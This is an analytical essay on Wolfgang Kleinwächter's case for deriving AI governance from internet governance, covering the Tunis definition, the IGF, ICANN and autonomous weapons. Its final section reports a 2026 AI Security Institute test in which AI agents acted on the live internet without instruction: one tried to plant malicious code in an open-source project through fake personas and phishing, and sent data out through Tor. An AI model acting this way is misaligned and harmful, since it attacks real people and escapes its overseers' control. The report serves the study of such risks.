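# Wolfgang Kleinwächter's argument that AI governance grows out of internet governance

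## Kleinwächter and the internet governance he helped to define

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, professor emeritus of internet policy at Aarhus University in Denmark, argues that the governance of artificial intelligence should grow out of the governance of the internet. In a statement for a UN consultation in April 2026, published in *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* on the industry website CircleID, he wrote that the debate on AI governance "doesn't start from scratch". It can use a definition that UN member states adopted in 2005, along with the related principles and institutions. He thinks AI needs more rules than the internet, however, because it is riskier and more autonomous.

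Internet governance means making and applying shared rules and procedures for the internet. It covers both the technical resources that keep the network running and public policy issues such as cybersecurity, the digital economy and human rights online. AI governance refers to the rules, institutions and practices that steer how people develop and use AI. Governments have agreed on a definition of internet governance but not of AI governance, and Kleinwächter's argument starts from that difference.

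He has spent more than two decades in and around the bodies he now recommends as a model. He sat on the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), the 40-member group that drafted the 2005 definition. He spent five years with the nominating committee of ICANN, the corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, including one year as the committee's chair, according to his author profile on CircleID. He served on ICANN's board from 2013 to 2015 and was special ambassador from 2014 to 2016 for the NetMundial Initiative, a follow-up to a 2014 conference in São Paulo on principles for governing the internet. Since January 2013 he has published an annual outlook on CircleID, and he writes regular reports for DENIC, the registry that runs Germany's .de domain.

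So he is judging a model he helped to build, and he is openly loyal to it. "Never change a winning team", he wrote of ICANN in his *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* on CircleID.

### Names, numbers and ICANN

To reach a website, a computer must first translate the site's domain name into a numerical IP address. The translation depends on the root zone file, a master list that points to the servers for every top-level domain, such as .org or .de. If two rival lists circulated, the same name could lead to different places, so the network needs a single list. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a private non-profit, coordinates it. Domain names, IP addresses, protocols and root servers make up the critical internet resources.

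In the early years engineers handled all this informally. Many of them did not think the internet needed governing, as the Working Group on Internet Governance recalled in its *Background Report* (2005). Then the World Wide Web brought in the public, domain names acquired commercial value, and companies and governments wanted to influence how the internet was run. In 1997 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, joined with other organisations in a plan for new top-level domains. The US government rejected the plan, and the ITU's own member states failed to ratify it the following year. ICANN was founded instead, on the principle that the private sector should lead, and took over the management of names and addresses in November 1998. Kleinwächter tells this story in his chapter of Drake's *The Working Group on Internet Governance* (2016), a volume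 of reflections by people who had taken part. He adds that many ITU officials and some member states never accepted the outcome.

ICANN did its central work under a contract with the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, and nobody could change the root zone file without the US government's authorisation. In its official report, the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) put this "unilateral control" first in its list of the most urgent problems.

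### The summit and the working group

The quarrel came to a head at the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The summit was about development, above all how poorer countries could gain from information technology, and the General Assembly resolution that convened it did not mention the internet. Domain names became prominent in February 2003, when a regional meeting in Beirut called for a "suitable international organization" to take charge of them. By September the United States backed ICANN as the place to negotiate such matters, while China backed the ITU. When a delegate raised the choice in a drafting session, the chair told everyone who did not represent a government to leave the room.

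Kleinwächter recalls a high risk that the Geneva summit would collapse over this. Governments saved it by leaving the disagreement unresolved and asking the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up a group, WGIG, to define internet governance, identify the policy issues and work out who should do what. Half of its 40 members came from governments and half from companies, civil society and the technical and academic communities. All had the same rights, which was new for the UN. Outside experts had advised its working groups before, but they could not vote or take part in the negotiations.

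The members had to decide how much the term should cover. On the narrow view, only critical internet resources needed special arrangements, and contracts would be the main instrument. The broad view also covered the internet's social, economic, cultural and political effects, and allowed for treaties. Kleinwächter remembers extensive discussion of the two, but by then the narrow view had little support in the written proposals. WGIG compared eleven proposed definitions, including ones from Syria, Siemens and the head of the ITU's standards bureau, and none was limited to names and numbers. Kleinwächter's own proposal was among the broadest. He described governance as the sum of the ways people and institutions "manage their common affairs", and did not mention the internet.

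The wording that prevailed came from the academics. William Drake, a researcher and WGIG member, drafted the first version after studying definitions from related fields, particularly international relations. The group then made a few amendments to the parts on the actors and their roles, the idea of sharing, and the two layers of technical development and use. Government negotiators took up the text in September 2005, and it went into the summit's final document word for word. Kleinwächter calls this "astonishing", since governments rarely adopt an expert group's language unaltered.

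### Paragraph 34, clause by clause

The definition is a single sentence in paragraph 34 of the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), and governments adopted it as a "working definition". It begins with "the development and application by governments, the private sector and civil society", so governance includes both making rules and putting them into practice, and governments do neither alone. The list omits engineers and academics. WGIG's members debated their place at length and treated them as a special case, because such experts also work for governments, companies and civil society groups.

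The members fought hard over the next four words, "in their respective roles". Some government representatives insisted on them. According to Kleinwächter, they wanted to protect the special status of states in public policy, and some saw the phrase as a safeguard for their right to control and censor the internet at home. The same members rejected an amendment saying that all the groups would work together "on equal footing" and blocked a paragraph on how the groups should interact. Nitin Desai, the UN official who chaired WGIG, ended the argument during the final night session by remarking that future generations should have some work left to do.

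These actors develop and apply "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes". WGIG explains that principles are basic facts or aims, such as open technical standards. Norms are general standards of behaviour, while rules require or forbid something specific. Programmes are joint activities such as monitoring or technical assistance.

Kleinwächter strongly emphasizes the word "shared". He argues that engineers built the internet on a habit of sharing, since the designers of its core protocol chose not to patent it and its standards body works by rough consensus. From this he concludes that governments agreed to shared decision-making in 2005, and that no state may use the phrase "respective roles" to justify deciding alone.

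The explanation that WGIG published at the time, in a background paper, requires much less. Under it, a mechanism is "shared" if the parties involved recognise that it exists and applies to them, even if one party supplied or even imposed it. The drafters wanted to describe governance as it was, good or bad, and deliberately left out the summit's demands that it be transparent and democratic. Not every member endorsed every word of the background paper, and WGIG did say in its official report that the definition "reinforces the concept of inclusiveness". Even so, Kleinwächter reads more into paragraph 34 than its drafters put there. The paragraphs around it give his reading mixed support. In paragraph 35 governments called policy authority over internet-related public policy issues "the sovereign right of States", but in paragraph 37 they said that a multistakeholder approach, in which governments,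 companies, civil society and the technical community all take part, should apply "as far as possible, at all levels".

The sentence ends with the object of this activity, the things "that shape the evolution and use of the Internet". Evolution refers to the technical side, such as the design of networks and standards, while use covers what people do online, from commerce to crime. The broad view prevailed because the wording includes both. Kleinwächter also derives from it what he calls a holistic approach, meaning that technical and political questions belong together. He draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that software and hardware regulate behaviour online much as laws do elsewhere, so engineers who write code also make policy.

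### A forum without the power to decide

WGIG agreed on a definition of internet governance but not on who should oversee the root zone, so it offered four models. In the first, a Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, would take over the US Commerce Department's functions and hold ICANN to account. In the second, no special oversight body was necessary. CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* noted in 2005 that the US government had said it did not intend to give up the root zone file. The Tunis summit left American control in place. Governments created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and promised one another "enhanced cooperation" on public policy, a phrase they argued about for years afterward.

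The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) began in 2006 as a place for discussion. The internet chapter of the Tunis Agenda, as published by the ITU, sets out its mandate. Participants may debate public policy on the internet, including critical internet resources. They may also exchange information, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". The forum's process is non-binding. It has no oversight function, does not replace any existing institution and has no part in the internet's technical operation. A Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) plans its programme.

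Observers have disagreed from the start about the value of such a body. The political scientist Milton Mueller argued that the forum resolved the summit's impasse because critics could keep raising their issues there without doing much harm to anyone who liked the status quo. One World Trust's *How the IGF Has Worked So Far*, which reports his view, adds that many governments send nobody to meetings that make no decisions. The Internet Society's *Internet Governance* (2025) holds that the IGF can still shape opinions and influence policy. There is some evidence for this. The researcher Dmitry Epstein pointed to a UN working group that began with only governments and admitted other participants after civil society groups objected. He attributed the change partly to habits formed at the IGF. The International Institute for Sustainable Development found the forum extremely useful for its own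 work, but could not say whether the discussions had improved decisions in more established bodies.

### The end of US oversight and the review of 2025

The United States eventually gave up its role, though it did not pass it to the UN. In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it intended to transfer its oversight to the "global multistakeholder community", according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, refers to the root zone and addressing functions that ICANN performs.) Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments spent more than two years on a plan. Some members of Congress called the transfer a giveaway that would let authoritarian regimes seize control, and four US states sued to stop it, but a federal judge refused to block it. The contract expired on 1 October 2016. Nineteen days later the NTIA (2016)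 released Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone file, from its duty to obtain US authorisation for changes to the file.

Accountability rules within ICANN replaced the contract. Under its revised bylaws, an "empowered community", in which governments take part through an advisory committee, can remove the board if it breaks those bylaws. In Kleinwächter's view, the arrangement has worked. His 2026 outlook lists attempts by some states to put critical internet resources under governmental control. They tried at WSIS, then through "enhanced cooperation", and in 2025 through a proposal for a separate governmental track at the IGF. Each attempt failed, but he thought another was possible at the ITU's conference in November 2026.

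The proposal for a governmental track came up during WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the summit. Until then the IGF had operated under temporary mandates, two of five years and one of ten. On 17 December 2025 UN member states adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which Kleinwächter's own texts date one or two days too early. They reaffirmed the Tunis definition, including "respective roles", and agreed that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder. They also made the IGF a permanent UN forum, but gave it no power to take binding decisions, and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for it.

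The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but more than a dozen states said they were dissatisfied with the text, and Kleinwächter calls the consensus fragile. In the resolution's chapter on AI, member states noted the work on a new scientific panel and welcomed a global dialogue on AI governance. The definition they reaffirmed applies only to the internet, and extending it to AI is Kleinwächter's idea.

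## Why he says AI governance need not start from scratch

Kleinwächter wrote his April 2026 statement as part of the preparations for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was to open in Geneva that July.

Kleinwächter argues that AI grew out of the internet and depends on it. He says "AI governance" has no agreed definition, just as "internet governance" had none before 2005. He identifies participation by all groups, sharing, and a holistic approach as the three elements of the definition agreed that year, and he thinks all three suit AI. He concludes that governments should improve the model they have instead of designing another, writing that "the wheel has to be enhanced and improved".

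These steps are separable, since AI governance could inherit a definition from internet governance without its principles, or inherit both without any of its institutions.

### A common history

"Without the Internet, there would be no AI", Kleinwächter writes. Taken literally, this is too strong. Milton Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* (2025) traces primitive forms of AI to the 1950s, before the internet existed. A weaker version of the claim is reasonable, since most people now reach AI services over the internet.

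The implications for governance are less clear. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (CircleID, 2026), Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and Internet Society trustee, grants that the internet and AI raise similar worries, such as surveillance, disinformation and harm to children, but denies that the same methods must therefore work for both.

Kleinwächter's own history provides a counterexample to the idea that dependence on an older network decides who governs a new technology. If it did, there would have been no ICANN. The early internet ran over telephone lines, yet the ITU did not get to manage it, and he thinks that was the right result. In *Regeln fürs Internet*, Kleinwächter (2019) pointed out that states had regulated the telegraph, radio, television and satellites through laws and treaties, while the internet spent its first decades largely outside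 state regulation.

He has stronger evidence than common origins. Participants in the IGF have discussed AI since the mid-2010s, and in 2021 the forum set up a policy network to examine how principles such as openness and accountability could be adapted to AI. In his report *IGF 2024 in Riyadh* on CircleID, he counted more than 30 sessions on AI at that year's forum. By 2025, nearly half of all sessions were about AI. When a UN advisory group proposed principles for AI in December 2023, including "adaptive multistakeholder collaboration", he remarked in his *Internet Governance Outlook 2024* on CircleID that they looked a little like "Internet Governance 2.0".

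So some principles of internet governance have already spread to AI governance. But people in internet governance seem to take more interest in AI governance than the other way round. According to Mok, many people in AI governance have never heard of ICANN. Kleinwächter also cites the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, UNESCO's recommendation of 2021 and the Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024. All three came from organisations of states. They show that AI governance already has a starting point, but not that it lies in internet governance.

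### A term without an agreed meaning

Kleinwächter has changed his position on whether AI needs a definition of its own. In his *Internet Governance Outlook 2023* on CircleID, he treated AI as one more subject on which the EU, the United States and others were writing rules. The 2024 outlook gave AI its own section, but he insisted there that the Tunis definition of internet governance already "addresses all the governance challenges of new developments, from AI to IoT" (the Internet of Things, or connected devices). He thought new labels such as "data governance" and "cyber governance" had brought more confusion than clarity. He feared "definition wars" if people kept "internet governance" for the technical side and invented other terms for the politics.

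In the 2026 statement he listed much the same terms, from cyber governance through data governance to AI governance, but drew a different conclusion and did not explain the change. He now wanted the UN's new scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to propose a comprehensive definition of AI governance.

The later position is easier to defend. The Tunis definition concerns whatever shapes "the evolution and use of the Internet". Rules for testing a diagnostic program that runs on an unconnected hospital computer shape neither. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) agreed not to exclude any potentially relevant issue, but it put trade and intellectual property in a separate category, for matters whose effects reach far beyond the internet and for which other organisations are already responsible. Much of AI would belong in that category.

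To get past the disagreement over terms, Kleinwächter turns to NETmundial+10, an April 2024 conference in São Paulo that marked ten years since the original NetMundial meeting. He credits its outcome document with two more general phrases, "digital policy processes" and "governance of the digital world". The first is in the subtitle of the NETmundial+10 (2024) statement, which pairs "Internet governance and digital policy processes". The second also appears in the final session's title, as given in Digital Watch's *Closing plenary* (2024). CircleID's *NETmundial+10* (2024) reports that Jovan Kurbalija, who writes on digital diplomacy, found the pairing helpful because it combined the two rival vocabularies. The pairing lets people who disagree about the terms work on the same text, but it leaves open whether AI governance is a branch of internet governance or a separate but related field.

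Konstantinos Komaitis and Jordan Carter, who have both worked for internet organisations, see AI governance as related to internet governance but separate from it. In *Internet Governance and Digital Governance* (2023), they reserve "internet governance" for the internet's underlying protocols and standards. They use "digital governance" for technologies that use this infrastructure but are distinct from it, such as AI. They compare digital governance issues to public health because the harms are serious, affect many users and can pass from one user to the next.

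This reading of the 2005 text is too narrow, since the drafters chose the broad view. But Komaitis and Carter also have a practical worry that Kleinwächter ought to share. They fear the "accidental dissolution" of internet governance into the much broader concerns of digital governance. Governments already claim a large role in AI. If AI rules count as internet governance, states that want control over domain names and IP addresses gain another opportunity to seek it.

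Mueller raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that "AI" is a label for many different machine-learning applications, all of which run on a worldwide system of distributed computing, and that there is no single technology to define. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, an earlier version of the paper, he writes that anyone who tries to govern AI ends up needing rules for data, semiconductors, cloud providers, software and the internet itself. He concludes that "'AI governance' is just digital governance". In a conference abstract for the same work, he warns that attempts to control the whole system for the sake of its AI applications are often unworkable or would concentrate extraordinary power.

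Mueller's case studies support Kleinwächter on continuity, finding that large-scale machine learning has existed since the rise of the internet and provoked the same policy concerns then as now. This is close to what Kleinwächter believed in 2024. But if Mueller is right, this undercuts Kleinwächter on the definition, because a panel that tries to define AI governance would be drawing a boundary where none exists. The comparison with 2005 also looks weaker, because the working group could begin from "a common understanding of the Internet" and had only the word "governance" to settle, while both "AI" and "governance" are now in dispute.

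A fair reply is that AI governance could be defined the way the group defined internet governance. The group wanted a definition that was adequate, generalizable, descriptive, concise and process-oriented. The result describes who makes rules and what kinds of rules they make, but does not define the internet. A definition of AI governance could likewise leave AI undefined, and each law could specify which systems it covers.

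### Putting AI into the Tunis definition

The simplest test of his claim is to write "AI" where the definition has "the Internet" and go through it clause by clause.

The opening of the definition, on the "development and application" of rules, fits AI easily, because AI governance involves both. The EU drafted an AI Act, and national authorities must then apply it by supervising products on the market.

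The list of actors in the World Summit on the Information Society's text has no separate place for engineers and academics. Applied to AI, the list would count a safety researcher at a company only as part of the private sector. Kleinwächter corrects this, without comment, by naming the technical community as a separate group.

The phrase "in their respective roles" can also be applied to AI, but it would give governments a bigger share of AI governance than they ever had of internet governance, which Kleinwächter may not like. The drafters listed lawmaking, treaties and oversight among the tasks of governments, and self-regulation and technical research among those of companies. This left non-governmental bodies with a large part of internet governance, because somebody had to run names, numbers and protocols from day to day. Few disputes about AI concern that kind of technical work. Whether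 a bank may let a program refuse loans, for example, is a question of public policy from the start, and the Tunis Agenda gives states authority over public policy. Komaitis and Carter accept this larger role for governments. They want input from other groups but regard states as the legitimate agents where the public interest is at stake.

The drafters used "shared" in a weak sense that covers even rules imposed by one party, so the EU's AI Act qualifies, as do the terms a company sets for its chatbot. Kleinwächter means shared decision-making, and hardly any current AI rules would meet that standard. Mok writes that AI governance today has neither bottom-up decisions nor a sharing of power, however one defines it. Kleinwächter's reading therefore turns the sentence from a description of how people govern AI into a demand about how they should. The drafters did not make that demand, though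 it may be a good one.

The closing words fit AI well. "Evolution" can cover the design and training of systems, and "use" what people do with them afterwards.

The definition of internet governance still makes sense when "AI" replaces "internet", but its drafters wanted wording that would generalise. It would work equally well for fisheries, civil aviation or almost anything else that several groups govern together, so the substitution proves less than it seems to.

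### From shared rules to open models

Kleinwächter stretches the 2005 text furthest in his second element. From "sharing" he infers that AI governance "has to be open", and he names open source and open data as important parts of it. In the definition, though, "shared" describes principles, norms and procedures that several parties hold in common, which does not oblige anyone to publish software or data. Banks in a payment network, for example, share security rules to keep card numbers secret.

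Other parts of the Tunis Agenda support his argument only a little. In paragraph 29, governments asked for transparent and democratic management of the internet, so he can cite that paragraph, though not the definition itself, to show that they supported transparency. They were more cautious about transferring technology to other countries. In a chapter on development finance, they called for transfers "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse.

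Kleinwächter could instead base the point on the engineers' habit of sharing, but Mok objects that open standards and open-source AI models are unrelated. An open standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together, while an open-source program is a product that others may copy and alter. The internet needs open standards, but many companies have built closed products on top of them. The internet's success is therefore a much stronger argument for common specifications than for releasing models.

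Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's core protocols, draws a more limited lesson. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* summarises a workshop at which he called the internet and AI "different beasts". He asked for safety, transparency and information about where training data comes from, and pointed to new protocols that could let AI agents from different makers communicate. A company could do all of this without releasing its model or data. Agent protocols are the closest parallel in AI to what the internet's engineers actually shared. Kleinwächter needs a separate argument for open source, and it would also have to address the risk that openness makes dangerous systems easier to misuse.

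### Code makers, layers and baskets

His third element, the holistic approach, rests on an older idea about who regulates technology. In his 2019 article he borrowed Lessig's contrast between "law makers" and "code makers". Lawmakers once defined the space in which engineers could innovate, but in the information age engineers define the space in which lawmakers have to act. Kleinwächter thought that the multistakeholder model and the IGF had given the two sides a way to cooperate, though he admitted that tension between the borderless network and sovereign states had grown. In 2024 he wondered whether AI would repeat the early years of the internet, when code developed faster than law.

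The contrast also applies to AI, but the code makers have changed. Open bodies that anyone could join developed the internet's protocols, whereas companies build many of the leading AI models in private. Mok sees "heavy 'corporate capture'" as the starting point for AI governance. Bringing code makers and lawmakers together is harder when the code makers have a commercial interest in what the lawmakers decide.

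Kleinwächter also divides the internet into layers. In the 2023 outlook he separated a transport layer, where everyone uses the same technical protocols, from an application layer of services and content, where there is "One World, 193 Jurisdictions" and no single approach fits all. He matched these layers with governance "of" the internet and governance "on" it, a distinction he traced to the Tunis definition. Some pioneers had expected the cooperative spirit of the transport layer to spread to the application layer, but he called this an illusion in a world of sovereign states.

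Kleinwächter does not assign AI to either layer, but Mok treats it as an application that runs on the internet, which he says is how most people see it. If Mok is right, Kleinwächter's own scheme places AI in the part of the internet where he found that the shared model had not taken hold, which is a reason to doubt his conclusion. Mok adds that hardly anyone wants "one world, one AI". Many governments welcome national AI systems as a way to protect their languages and cultures, whereas a national internet sounds to most people like censorship.

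His best answer is a "political protocol", an idea he has promoted since at least 2019. The internet's technical protocols let separate networks exchange data without merging them. He argues that governments need something similar to make separate negotiations and national laws compatible. He explicitly did not want one central negotiation modeled on the Paris climate agreement. Applied to AI, a political protocol would require much less than common rules, and it could last despite deep disagreement between states. He has not spelled out what it would contain.

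Kleinwächter groups the issues into what he calls baskets. In 2019 he named four areas of negotiation: cybersecurity, the digital economy, human rights and new technologies. The last of these included AI and the Internet of Things. The 2026 outlook has five baskets, with AI in its own alongside cybersecurity, the digital economy, human rights and critical internet resources. AI also appears in other baskets, with autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command under cybersecurity, a possible AI bubble under the digital economy, and predictive policing under human rights.

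This overlap is a good argument for the holistic approach. A rule on cybersecurity can also affect trade and privacy, as he warned in 2019, and separate negotiators may not notice. In 2024 he wrote in *The role of governments in policy and regulation in the digital sphere*, published in Global Information Society Watch, that for AI and similar issues there was "no alternative to a holistic approach". But Mueller would expect the same overlap if AI were not a separate subject. Once weapons, markets and policing are assigned to the other baskets, it is hard to say what a definition of AI governance should still cover.

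### Who gets a say

Kleinwächter defends the multistakeholder principle by arguing that no group can manage AI alone. He warns that if one group dictated the rules, the result could be subordination, exploitation and "political tyranny". This is a sound reason not to leave AI to a single group, but it does not settle how much power each group should have, or whether a company should help decide a rule that binds it or only give advice.

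Critics of the model point out that open participation favours those who can afford to take part. The drafters of the Tunis definition recognised this in 2005, when they reported that taking part in some international organisations was "limited and expensive", above all for developing countries, indigenous peoples, civil society groups and small firms. Frequent meetings in distant places made participation harder. In AI the gap in resources is enormous. Kurbalija (2024), in *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, warns of "fake multistakeholderism", in which trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities take part together and nobody corrects for the difference between them. He thinks the outcome is superficial at best and manipulative at worst.

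People who take part in a consultation may still have no influence on the outcome. Kleinwächter made this complaint about the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the AI panel and the Global Dialogue. In his *Internet Governance Outlook 2025* on CircleID, he wrote that two-minute speaking slots were not enough without a procedure for carrying the comments into the final negotiations. The 2026 consultation he contributed to had the same problem on a larger scale. The first round alone drew 368 requests to speak, and the UN secretariat received more than 1,500 written contributions, including his.

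The best reply to all this is the *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, which participants at the NETmundial+10 conference in São Paulo wrote for running open consultations. According to Kurbalija, the first guideline deals with imbalances of power and proposes steps to strengthen weaker groups. Under the guidelines, organisers should also monitor progress, evaluate the results and change the process if necessary. The guidelines apply to digital policy as well as internet governance, so they cover AI. Kleinwächter has urged the UN to use them.

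The São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines are voluntary, and UN member states have only "taken note" of them. Participants at a later session questioned how widely such methods could be used, citing digital trade at the World Trade Organization, where multistakeholder approaches are not well understood, according to Digital Watch's *Workshop 11 Sao Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*. The guidelines can help an organiser who wants to share influence, but they give weaker groups no way to force an unwilling organiser to do so.

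Still, participation is the element that best withstands criticism. Mok rejects ICANN as a model for AI but wants AI governance to become more multistakeholder. He says civil society's role in ICANN was imperfect but existed from the beginning, unlike in AI.

### Improving the model without copying it

Kleinwächter does not make clear how much he would change when he talks of improving the wheel. Ahead of the UN's 2025 review of internet policy, he saw no need for new institutions. A year earlier he had been more open to them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had suggested the UN's climate science panel. In the 2024 outlook, Kleinwächter asked why nobody took inspiration from a multistakeholder body instead: "Would something like an ICANN make sense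 for AI?"

An ICANN for AI would be a new institution built on an old model, rather than an extension of existing ones. Kleinwächter's 2026 statement leaves it out and asks only for a definition and better links between existing bodies. Kurbalija's arguments give this more modest version practical support. He counts more than 1,000 initiatives and proposals on AI and ethics, and argues that small and developing countries lack the staff to follow them all, so each new forum marginalizes them further. He also thinks a new body cannot make up for missing political will. He suggests that anyone who wants to found one should first name the function it would perform, and this would apply to an ICANN for AI too.

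## Where AI differs from the internet: risk, autonomy and critical resources

Kleinwächter expects the internet governance model to need changes to fit AI. In his April 2026 statement on CircleID, he named AI's greater risks and greater autonomy as its two main differences from the internet. He concluded from the greater risks that AI needs regulation, a view in slight tension with his admiration for ICANN.

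### Knives and cars

Kleinwächter writes that twenty-five years ago people saw the internet mainly as a technology full of opportunities, and the risks they worried about concerned the technical security of networks. He considers the risks of AI higher, and political. He borrows a comparison that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. People can use an ordinary knife for good or bad purposes, but it remains a tool, whereas AI is like a knife that can make other knives, which then escape human control.

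To argue for regulating AI, Kleinwächter cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, who compared AI regulation with the rules for making cars. Driving on a hill without brakes is dangerous, and driving without a steering wheel is worse. Because the law regulates both parts, Kleinwächter concludes that AI governance needs rules "much more than Internet Governance". Engineers could handle the internet's daily operations "without any high risks", which he thinks ICANN has demonstrated since US oversight ended in 2016.

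The car comparison and Harari's image don't fit together very well. Inspectors know how a car's brakes should work and can test them before the car leaves the factory, but Harari is worried about products that nobody has inspected because another machine made them. If he is right, approval before sale will not be enough, and someone will have to keep watching afterwards. The car comparison also suggests a different model from internet governance, because states write the safety rules for cars. UN Secretary-General Guterres made similar comparisons in July 2026, also to industries that nobody runs the way ICANN runs domain names. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), he named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because their makers had to answer for them.

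The contrast with ICANN is lopsided too, because Kleinwächter compares all of AI with one part of the internet, although he helped to write a definition that covers much more. Under that broader definition, the internet already has binding law. His 2026 outlook on CircleID describes a UN cybercrime convention that 72 states had signed by the end of 2025, and an older Council of Europe convention. The same outlook opens with how the hopes of 2000 turned into fears, including fears of censorship, mass surveillance and attacks on democracy, which are political risks that came from the internet. He has therefore shown a clear difference between AI and domain names, and between AI today and the internet as people saw it in 2000, but the difference between AI and the internet of 2026 is smaller.

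The phrase "without any high risks" understates the danger even for names and numbers. AFRINIC, the registry that allocates IP addresses in Africa, lost its board in 2024 after a series of lawsuits over blocks of addresses. The African Union and the government of Mauritius intervened, and calls for state oversight grew. In his July to August review for DENIC, Kleinwächter cites the election of a new board and the choice of a new chief executive as evidence that the community can manage a crisis "without external interference". That description fits poorly, since the dispute went through the courts and drew in a government. Still, a registry without a board is much less dangerous than a machine that nobody can stop, so his claim about risk holds as a difference of degree.

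A "risk-based approach" usually means that legal duties increase with the harm an application could do. Vint Cerf argued for this at the IGF workshop in June 2025, according to the transcript on Digital Watch. He thought that companies using AI to offer medical diagnosis or financial advice should have to show that they had taken widely agreed steps to protect users, and should face liability. Alejandro Pisanty, another participant, warned that rules written for AI in general would hold back uses that do not need them, such as modelling proteins. He would start from the existing rules for medical devices and government purchasing. If Cerf and Pisanty are right, much of AI governance will grow out of the rules for medicine, finance and procurement, and internet governance will be only one of several sources.

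### Weapons that choose their targets

Much of the internet runs automatically, but Kleinwächter points out that an institution always stood behind the servers and the companies that register domain names. He thinks AI has reached a new level of autonomy. His example is a weapon that identifies a person by face recognition and decides to kill them. He demands "a human in the loop" for such decisions, meaning that a person must make or approve them before the machine acts. He holds that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines violates basic humanity, so making the weapon more accurate would not answer his objection.

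Kleinwächter had already campaigned on autonomous weapons. In June 2025 he moderated an IGF session on them, and that August he and 33 other academics signed the Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems. CircleID's *Learning from History* (2025) contains the text and his introduction. The signatories came from 21 countries, and many were veterans of internet governance, including Cerf and William Drake. They modelled the appeal on Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, and timed it for the eightieth anniversaries of the Potsdam Agreement and the bombing of Hiroshima.

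The signatories distinguish autonomous weapons, which allow targeted strikes, from nuclear weapons, which exist for mass destruction. They see the danger of autonomous weapons in the loss of "meaningful human control", which could make it easier to resort to violence and allow deployment on a scale that existing law cannot handle. They ask world leaders to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands, and recall that hostile powers negotiated disarmament agreements in the 1960s and 1970s.

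The Potsdam Call does not specify what a treaty should contain, but Kleinwächter's 2026 outlook describes a "two-tier approach" that emerged from more than ten years of UN talks. States would ban weapons that operate outside human control, as they ban chemical and biological weapons, and would apply the Geneva Conventions to the rest. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to six, with seven abstentions, to invite governments to finish the elements of an agreement. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the six opposed. Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reported that the UN and the Red Cross repeated their joint call for bans and restrictions in August 2026.

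The line such a treaty has to draw is blurry. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Cerf reminded the IGF session that computers have been part of weapon systems from the beginning, since ENIAC, one of the first, calculated ballistics. A landmine kills without a human in the loop or any software. AI adds the ability to pick out a particular person, which is frightening, but it did not introduce autonomy into war. Some states also want autonomous weapons for protection. A crew under missile attack, for example, may have no time to approve each shot. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *The Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems* treats these weapons as both a defensive capability and a source of risk for Poland.

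Kleinwächter's strongest example of autonomy comes from a field where the internet model has little to offer, because weapons are negotiated by diplomats who represent states and aim at a treaty. The UN decided to open a three-day exchange on military AI in 2026 to all groups, and he wondered whether this was a reason for hope, but the exchange was informal.

### A test that reached real people

A civilian case from July 2026 tests Kleinwächter's claim about autonomy better than a hypothetical weapon does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times, using several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to results quoted by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity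 Challenges* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

In the most serious run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. To get the code approved, it created fake personas and sent phishing emails to developers, "all without human instruction", according to The Record. On 28 July AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed code change and stopped the tests.

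AISI had set up unusual conditions by deliberately giving the models internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and AISI was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario. The agent may therefore have misread its situation, but the developers it targeted were real.

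Kleinwächter is right that this goes beyond ordinary automation. A domain name server looks up an address in a way its operator can predict, whereas here people set a goal and the agent chose the means, including the victims. But his claim that the internet differs because an institution always stood behind its machines needs correcting, since institutions stood behind this agent too. Anthropic had trained the model, and AISI had set the task, opened the connection and removed the filters. They lacked control over what the agent did next. The internet was not always under such control either, as computer worms were spreading in ways their creators could not control as early as 1988.

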